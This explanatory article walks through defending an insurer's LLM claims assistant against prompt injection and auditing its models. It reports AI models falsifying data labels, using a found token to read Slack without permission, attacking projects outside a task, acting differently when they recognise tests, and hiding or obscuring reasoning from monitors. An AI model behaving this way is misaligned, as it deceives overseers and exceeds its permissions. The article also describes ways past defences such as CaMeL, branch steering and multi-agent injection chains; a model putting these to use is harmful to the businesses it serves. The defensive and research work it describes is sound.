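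Attackers adapt to defences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers wrote new attacks for it. That model is old, but the problem persists. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites filters and trained defences against which attack success rose from near zero to over 90% once attackers adapted. In its own test of a defence that checks actions outside the model, attack success was 4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after, though this result is preliminary and comes from a tiny sample (n = 3).

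A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 100 emails give a 63% chance of at least one success. For this reason, Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security.

These defences can also make models worse at ordinary work. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four defences, and all of them reduced the number of injected instructions that models followed but made models leave out more legitimate content. With two of them, SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, almost no attacks succeeded on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Among the cases where that model had followed the injected instruction without a defence, SecAlign led it to handle the text correctly in 54.0% and leave the content out in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it handled the text correctly in 26.8% and left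 the content out in 60.3%. At the insurer, the assistant could ignore a sentence such as "please pay for the rug first and the floor later", which looks like an instruction but is part of the claim.

Filters are still worth having on the one path the insurer cannot cut, as long as the reviewer records their effect as a measured rate against specific attacks.

### One claim through CaMeL

Another approach tracks where each value came from and lets ordinary code decide what may happen to it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several such systems. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025.

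CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of using two models, in which a privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but cannot use tools. This stops an email from adding steps to the plan, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that untrusted text can still change the data those steps use. For example, if the plan is to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, malicious text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The planned steps then run unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker.

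CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one step at a time. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, whereas the insurer's users are the customers, whom it cannot trust. The insurer would therefore have to make its own standing instruction the trusted request ("settle the next claim") and treat the customer's email as data. For the ruined rug, the privileged model might write this plan before anything opens the email:

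```
email    = read_email()
customer = find_customer(email.confirmed_sender)
claim    = quarantined_model("Find the cause and the amount", email.text)
clause   = find_clause(customer.policy, claim.cause)
covered  = quarantined_model("Is this covered? Yes or no", clause, email.text)
if covered:
    pay(customer.account, claim.amount)
else:
    pass_to_employee(email)
```

The interpreter then works through it:

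1. It reads the email and tags the text as coming from an outsider. It tags the sender's address as trusted, because the mail server has confirmed it.
2. It finds the customer's record, which gives the account number a trusted tag.
3. The quarantined model returns "water damage" and 240. Both values inherit the outsider's tag, because they came from the email.
4. The quarantined model compares the clause with the email and answers yes. This answer inherits the tag too.
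5. The payment policy checks that the account came from the customer's record, that the amount is within 500 euros, and that the request has not already led to a payment. All three hold, so the tool pays 240 euros.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to pay somebody else. Only the quarantined model reads it, and the plan has no step that pays another account. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the account number from the email, the number's tag would show where it came from and the policy would deny the payment. The limit on where the money goes therefore holds whatever either model outputs, assuming the interpreter and the policy are correct.

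The email still influences whether the payment happens, through the yes-or-no answer. A policy that refused any action that depends on an outsider's text would prevent the assistant from ever paying a claim. The insurer therefore has to write an exception for this answer and for the amount, and limit the damage in other ways.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in most tests, but it also leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. In *Kairos*, with CaMeL's policies switched on, attack success on Qwen3.6-35B fell from 28.3% to 0.4%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. An adapted version of CaMeL in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Both papers present rival systems, so there was little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

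*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also proposes an alternative, but its reruns separate the drop in task completion caused by the policies from the drop caused by the two-model design. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL without policies completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with both models. The policies did stop the few attacks that had succeeded without them.

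Garby and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the banking attacks (97 of 144 combinations of task and attack) needed a tool that the plan would never use. Isolating the planner is enough to stop these attacks. For example, an attempt to steal money fails if the task is only to summarise recent transactions. At the insurer, almost every plan includes a payment, so the policies have to stop a larger share of attacks than the benchmark averages suggest.

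Much of the loss in completed tasks may occur because models cannot write the plan properly. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL prevented the attack but did not complete the user's task. In 84% of them, the model stopped after at most two tool calls. The paper presents this as CaMeL's performance without adjustment for the model it used, MiniMax-M2.7. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but only 13.4 for the two strongest. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the full loss would probably be larger.

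The insurer could avoid some of this overhead because its claims are alike. Programmers could write the plan above once, have someone review it, and use it for every simple claim. Unusual claims would go to an employee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) similarly suggests storing known safe plans for common requests.

Tasks that change as they go along are harder to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to prepare branches for every pop-up and error the agent might meet, so plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *AgentDyn* (2026) also found that defences lose more performance on tasks of this kind. Under attack, Meta's SecAlign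 model completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, where tasks change more.

*INFUSE* (2026) applied a CaMeL-style control to agents that run shell commands, and tested it and another control of this kind on five models. It found no clear security benefit from either. In nine of the ten comparisons, the uncertainty range overlapped with the undefended agent's, and only a defence inside the model clearly helped. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. A likely explanation is that policies are harder to write for shell commands, which can do almost anything, than for actions with a fixed meaning, such as "pay this account". A mention of CaMeL in a product's documentation is therefore weak evidence of security until somebody has tested the product's actual policies.

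### Wrong content, bad policies and tired approvers

CaMeL cannot verify that the content of an email is true. If a customer invents a leak and attaches a convincing receipt, the tags are still correct, the policy allows the payment, and the insurer loses 240 euros.

Garby and colleagues give strong evidence that this limit applies to the whole family of designs. Their own system resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay according to its instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. They count four independent systems whose remaining failures are of this kind or a similarly unavoidable one, and CaMeL's original paper excludes this case from the threats it covers. But the insurer's business is essentially to read documents from outside and pay the amounts claimed in them, so the assistant depends on fraud checks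 and payment limits no matter how well it tracks its data.

A false answer can also determine which branch of a correct plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, showed that misleading content on a web page could send their agent down a harmful branch that the planner had written for another purpose. They also found ways around extra checks, such as asking a second model. FIDES has an option to let through answers with few possible values, such as yes or no, because they give an attacker little influence, but one such answer decides whether the insurer pays.

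A policy can also be wrong, or the interpreter may fail to enforce it. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. In one, a program changes a public value only if a secret number is low. When the number is high, the program skips that step and the interpreter never adds a secrecy tag, even though the unchanged value reveals that the number is high. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and unlimited retries can reveal the rest piece by piece. These leaks threaten the privacy of the insurer's customers more than the insurer's money.

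Even a plan written by the privileged model may let untrusted text choose the actions. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that looked up a tool for each instruction, which put the file's author back in control. Someone at the insurer should read the plans for this pattern.

Companies also have to keep their policies up to date. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and says the prospect of ordinary users thinking about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent policies. The insurer can probably maintain its policies because it has only three tools and a reply function.

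When a policy can't decide, CaMeL can ask a person. If 5% of the insurer's requests needed approval, employees would see 500 a day. At one minute each, that is more than eight hours of work. Most of the requests would be harmless, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk, so that reading public information needs no approval, a change inside the user's own files needs a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer needs a strong one. For the insurer, this would mean asking about payments above, say, 100 euros and never about look-ups. The reviewer can also add a few obviously bad requests to the queue each month and count how many the employees approve.

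Approvers may be tired, and an assistant's summary can also mislead them by repeating a hostile sentence from the email as if it came from the insurer. The employee's screen should therefore show the original email.

### Checking the whole plan and several agents

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire plan before it starts. Their program turns the plan into a map of possible steps and uses a model checker, a standard tool for testing such maps, to look for a route that breaks a rule. One of their rules is

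AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every route". The rule therefore forbids any plan that could send money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The insurer would have to drop the condition on the amount, because the amount always comes from a customer's email. It could also require every route to end in a payment, a refusal or a referral to an employee, so that no claim gets lost. CaMeL's own policies cannot easily express this kind of requirement, that something must eventually happen.

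If a plan fails, the checker returns the offending route and the privileged model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It also can't cover facts known only during the run, such as the amount in the email, so the policies still have to cover those.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that no untrusted value loses its tag unless the plan explicitly removes it. They checked the proof with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies. The proof assumes that developers label the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool, so a reviewer still has to confirm both.

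Guarantees that hold for one agent can fail when several work together. This matters to insurers because Allianz's Project Nemo already uses seven agents on each claim. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One agent fetched data that contained a hostile instruction, and the agent in charge included a summary of that data in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, some request can cause this kind of failure in any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data.

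Their remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately, as programmers did with SQL, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. On the industrial tasks, the separate channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points. If the insurer gives fraud checks to a second agent, the reviewer should add the message between the agents to the list of inputs.

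### When an ordinary flaw completes the path

Software bugs can also create paths that aren't in any design document. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites where its user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new conventional security flaws. At first the team thought attackers could not exploit them because of other protections.

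CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. This account comes from OpenAI, which had agreed to the test, but the company has little reason to exaggerate the success rate.

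CAISI's team included experts in both code review and model testing. A reviewer who examined only the code might have rated both flaws as minor, while one who tested only the model might have learned that it sometimes followed hostile text, but not how much an attacker could gain from this.

A case from June 2026 also involved connections that a user had already approved. The security firm Zenity found a flaw that could give an attacker a hidden agent that had access to those connections and took orders from emails. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after its disclosure.

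The insurer's reviewer should therefore rate each ordinary security finding again, assuming that an outsider controls the model. For example, an earlier tester may have found that the look-up tool mishandles unusual policy numbers, and rated the flaw as low risk because only the insurer's own software can call the tool. But the assistant calls the tool whenever an email arrives, so anyone who can send it an email may be able to reach the flaw.

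## Testing the model's behaviour and reading its stated reasoning

Payment limits and data tracking reduce the damage from a bad decision, but the model still decides each claim. The insurer's reviewer has to estimate how often it decides wrongly. With black-box access, the reviewer can base that estimate only on the model's behaviour in tests and the reasons it writes down.

Some tests give a definite answer. If one hostile email gets a false claim paid, the assistant can be made to pay false claims, however well it does on other tests. Tests can also show which of two models handles the same 500 claims better. A test run without any failures is harder to interpret.

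### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the assistant makes a wrong payment on a fraction p of requests, and the reviewer tests n requests, picked independently from the same kind of traffic. Each test has a chance of 1 − p of going well, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

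(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about ten wrong payments a day, totalling up to 5,000 euros. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 tests would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

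The insurer would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day, and about 11 million to lower it to one a year. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 16 a day.

The tests also have to be independent. If the reviewer writes 100 emails and has a program reword each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than the original 100 would, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%, or 300 failures a day. Even with 3,000 independent tests, a grader who misses one failure in ten raises the bound from ten failures a day to eleven.

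Most importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave the company's flagship model a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the failure rate with the explanation is below 0.015%, so the rate without it was at least 11 times as high. An evaluator who always included the explanation would have reported a very low failure rate that did not apply to the ordinary prompt.

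### Triggers that random tests miss

Suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million ordinary emails. The chance of seeing the trigger at least once in 3,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The reviewer would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. In daily use, some customer would write the trigger by accident about once every 100 days.

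An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every email. As with prompt injection, the failure rate then depends on how many emails the attacker sends, which nobody can measure before deployment.

The rule of three is therefore useful for mistakes that honest customers encounter by chance, such as a misread policy clause. To test for attacks, the reviewer has to search for bad inputs rather than sample ordinary ones, and a search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

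### Automated auditors

Models can do much of this searching. To use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. In an early trial with 111 seed instructions and 14 leading models, Anthropic found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

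For the claims assistant, a seed instruction might tell the auditor to play a customer whose claim the insurer has refused, and to try to get the money within ten emails without new evidence. If the assistant asks for a receipt, the auditor can invent one. A fixed list of test emails can't adapt like this, and a human tester would need far longer to hold hundreds of such conversations.

The auditor is trying to cause failures, so a wrongful payment in five of 50 conversations doesn't mean that 10% of customers would get one. The reviewer should investigate each failure individually. The judge can be wrong, so staff should read the transcripts with the worst scores and a random sample of the others.

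Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires tests that resemble real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given its coding agent and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged run, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

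The insurer could similarly run claims that its staff have already settled through the real pipeline, with a dummy payment tool, and compare the results with the staff's decisions. This would give a fair estimate of ordinary mistakes, but few of these claims would contain attacks designed for the assistant, because they were submitted before it existed.

### A secret loyalty that auditors missed

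An audit, whether automated or not, depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this on models with a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. They modified the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 in three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The modified models encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help a certain politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

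In 200 conversations that met these conditions, each of the three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty from the models' text alone. They asked the models directly, gave them the start of an answer or of private notes to continue, had them continue raw text, and let them write both sides of a conversation. For each technique and level of knowledge, they collected 30 outputs from each model.

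| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Petri did little better. Even when it was given both the politician and the situation, its scores did not always separate the modified models from the originals, and with less information they could not do so reliably. People who read the transcripts from the runs with both pieces of information found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the modified models' conversations. But the smallest unmodified model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so prompts this pointed can produce false alarms.

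The top three rows of the table cover 450 outputs per model, with no detections. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the detection rate for prompts of that kind, though the true bound is somewhat higher because prompts were repeated. The bound is correct for those prompts but almost useless for ruling out the loyalty, which the same models showed in about 70% of the conversations that met its conditions.

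At the insurer, a loyal model might recommend one repair company whenever a customer mentions water damage. A reviewer who tested only for fraudulent payments would miss this. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing possible beneficiaries and situations systematically, but warn that the number of audits quickly becomes prohibitive. With 1,000 companies, 100 situations and 20 audits of each combination, the reviewer would need 2 million audits.

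The experiment may overstate how hard detection is. The loyalty did not appear reliably in Petri's conversations even when the auditor had all the information, so some of the audits may have failed because the behaviour was so narrow. Lamerton and Roger also tested only black-box methods and expect that white-box ones may work better.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. A monitor model rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When only one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. The insurer can't do this check for its hosted model, but it can ask whether the supplier has. Even if the supplier checked and found nothing, the data could still contain harmful examples that look innocent, like the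 number sequences that passed on a preference for owls.

### When the model recognises a test

Tests are also less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The questions included whether the conversation came from an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

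The result is the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model was best at recognizing tests, which suggests the problem is growing.

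These figures are hard to measure well. Differences between the models that wrote the real conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude's conversations the most natural. Questions chosen for one model can also understate another's ability. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it considers unprompted that it might be in one or acts on that. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

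In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning text mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Suppose the insurer's model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 41.1% of the 3,000 tests. Only the other 1,767 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises from ten failures a day to 17. If it recognises 90%, only 300 tests count and the bound is 100 a day. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and it may be most likely to recognise the tests that offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave. The real bound could therefore be much higher than this rough calculation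 suggests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking tasks and found that it sometimes attacked software projects outside the task. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated, the result is less alarming. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

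*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that a model's behaviour depends on the kind of test it thinks it is in, and that models are more likely to comply with a request they see as a test of their capabilities. It recommends reporting awareness of each kind of test separately rather than as one overall rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which replicated the phenomenon on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

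Some evidence suggests that evaluation awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's good results. In OpenAI's rerun of past tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed any, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks for very long-term goals. He also says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings.

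More realistic tests help. Anthropic says that Dish, an add-on for the third version of Petri, runs tests with the model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. The insurer's staff can more easily check a random sample of live claims after the assistant has decided them. The model can't recognise these as tests because staff choose the sample only after it has made its decisions. Holding the payments for an hour would let staff correct the mistakes they find.

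### Checking the reasons a model gives

The insurer can also ask the model to give a reason for each decision. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether such reasons can reveal a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories. Their auditor can't see inside the model and doesn't know the trigger, but has 256 ordinary inputs for comparison.

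The method relies on a side effect of simple backdoors. The attacker has trained the model to give a certain label when the trigger appears, but not to justify it. The reason then often has little to do with the text. Liu and Zou's main test gives each reason a score:

D = 1 − (share of the reason's content words that appear in the input)

The full version also compares the reason with each clause of the input, and uses whichever of the two measures shows the closer match. Suppose the customer writes "My washing machine leaked and ruined the rug", and the assistant marks the claim as covered and gives the reason "washing machine leaked, ruined rug". All five words appear in the email, so D is 0. If a trigger in another copy of the email makes the assistant give the reason "valid accidental damage, documents complete", none of the words appear in the email, so D is 1. The auditor sends a case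 to a human if its score is unusually high compared with ordinary inputs with the same label.

Liu and Zou tried this on two models with 7 billion parameters, five sets of texts and four kinds of backdoor. At least 98.7% of the attacks worked without the audit. The audit reduced that to at most 1.9% in 37 of the 40 combinations, but about half still worked in the worst combination. It also wrongly flagged up to 3.7% of ordinary inputs. At that rate, the insurer's staff would have 370 extra claims to read each day.

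Liu and Zou then trained the backdoored model to give plausible reasons along with the attacker's label, and tested it on news articles. Even when the auditor accepted false alarms on 10% of ordinary inputs, between 69% and 92% of attacks got through. In a more elaborate audit, the auditor asked the model to quote its evidence, then checked whether it gave the same label to the quotes alone and to the text without them. Between 46% and 63% of attacks still got through, which is far too many for automatic approval, partly because this audit relies on the compromised model to check itself. They conclude that a model's explanations are useful to an auditor but don't guarantee that its labels can be trusted.

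### Chain of thought as testimony

Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer. The computation takes place in the activations, and nothing forces the text to mention everything that influenced the answer, so a reviewer can't treat it as a log of the computation. Like testimony, it can be accurate, incomplete or misleading, and a reviewer can compare it with other evidence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but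 no mention of the hint that had changed it.

Both models are old now, but the reviewer can use the same design on the claims assistant if the supplier shows the chain of thought. The reviewer would send a claim for 240 euros twice, once with a line saying that a colleague has already approved 400 euros. If the assistant pays more the second time and its reasoning discusses only the state of the rug, the reasoning has left out the cause of the higher payment.

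The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside the Astra model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning gives a monitor less evidence of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a programming task. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the correct one.

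Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often nearly empty, and much of the gap with Sol disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. But in two of the test environments, the gap remained even for long ones. OpenAI found cases where a change in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change, much as in the hint experiments.

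Astra is also much better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. A monitor would have learned nothing from that text about how Astra reached its answer.

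OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This limit offers less reassurance because Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI's work as suggesting that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. A simple claim for 240 euros probably needs very little reasoning, so the insurer's routine decisions are among those where the chain of thought is the weakest evidence.

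### Why reviewers should still read it

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions. Actions alone often don't show whether a model made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. AISI examined a subset of runs from its hacking tests and found that Astra had considered the task's limits in its reasoning every time, yet the model often went beyond them. Without the reasoning text, investigators could have assumed that Astra had overlooked the limits.

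The reviewer should give more weight to incriminating reasoning than to innocent reasoning. If the assistant's chain of thought includes a plan to follow the email's instruction to approve a claim, the insurer has a strong reason to investigate. If the chain of thought discusses only the policy clause, the email may still have caused the approval. A count of suspicious chains of thought is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of such approvals, and the reviewer should check it against the payments.

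How developers train a model affects how far auditors can trust its stated reasoning. If developers reward chains of thought that look harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text while its behaviour stays the same. Developers who want to keep the text useful therefore avoid grading it directly and reward only the outcome. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra was under no significant pressure of this kind, but the model's control over its chain of thought increased during training, and the company is still investigating why. Avoiding direct grading seems sensible, but this increase suggests that it isn't enough to keep the chain of thought reliable.

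The model's design may matter too. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times, so that more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the change in controllability. The safety experts Fortune quoted were more worried that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

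Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. The company now says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It is also studying alternatives, such as monitoring activations and training models to confess.

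The insurer can ask its supplier whether it grades the chain of thought during training, and whether monitorability has fallen since the previous version. If the supplier provides the reasoning, the insurer should store it with each claim's record. Its engineers should not keep adjusting the template until the reasoning no longer looks suspicious. Like grading the chain of thought during training, this may remove the warning without stopping the wrongful payments.

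## Examining the model's weights and activations

An auditor with white-box access can record or change a model's activations, or train its weights a little further and observe the result. Lamerton and Roger thought these methods might find the narrow loyalty that their black-box audits had missed.

The insurer can't do any of this to its hosted model, but it can ask what the supplier or an outside auditor did. It can also examine the open weights that its backup LLM is based on.

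| Tool | What the auditor puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from labelled examples | The probability that a new input has the labelled property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A few active features for each token |
| Logit lens | Activations from a middle layer | The tokens that this layer already favours |
| Steering vector | Activations from two contrasting texts | Answers from a model pushed in one direction |
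| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in English | An answer in English |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | The weights and examples of a suspected behaviour | How readily the model learns that behaviour |

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain one particular piece of information, such as whether an email includes an instruction to the assistant. The auditor runs a few thousand labelled emails through the model and records the activations h of one layer. Ordinary statistical fitting then finds a weight for each activation (together called w) and a constant b, so that

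p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for emails with an instruction and close to 0 for the others. Here w · h is the sum of each weight times the matching activation, as in the toy model.

In the toy example, "refund order please" gave activations of 1.0 and 0.5. If the probe has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and p is 62%. Another email with activations of 0.2 and 0.8 gives a sum of −1.4, and p is 20%.

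A probe can fit accidental patterns in a layer with thousands of activations, so the auditor has to test it on emails that were not used in the fitting. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The auditor also has to know what to label, so a probe cannot find a behaviour that nobody suspects.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that approximates the activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary, and training sets the dictionary as well:

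f = max(0, E h + c)

ĥ = D f + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Training adjusts the values of E, c, D and d. Each value in f measures how active one feature is, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's dictionary entry. The loss rises if the rebuilt activations ĥ are far from the real ones or if many features are active at once. The setting λ balances these two penalties.

Take the toy's activations of 1.0 and 0.5 again, with a dictionary of three features and all the constants at zero.

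| Feature | Weights in E | Sum | Value in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and −3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 and 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only feature 3 is active. If its dictionary entry is 0.9 and 0.5, the rebuilt activations are 0.9 and 0.5, and the squared error is 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.11.

This calculation doesn't show what feature 3 means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual next step, in which a person or another model looks at the inputs where a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. If feature 3 is most active on requests for money back, it might be labeled "refunds". According to the paper, a label that performs well may fail when the data change. So when an auditor finds "refunds" in a list of features, the label is a guess based on other texts.

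### Lenses, steering and oracles

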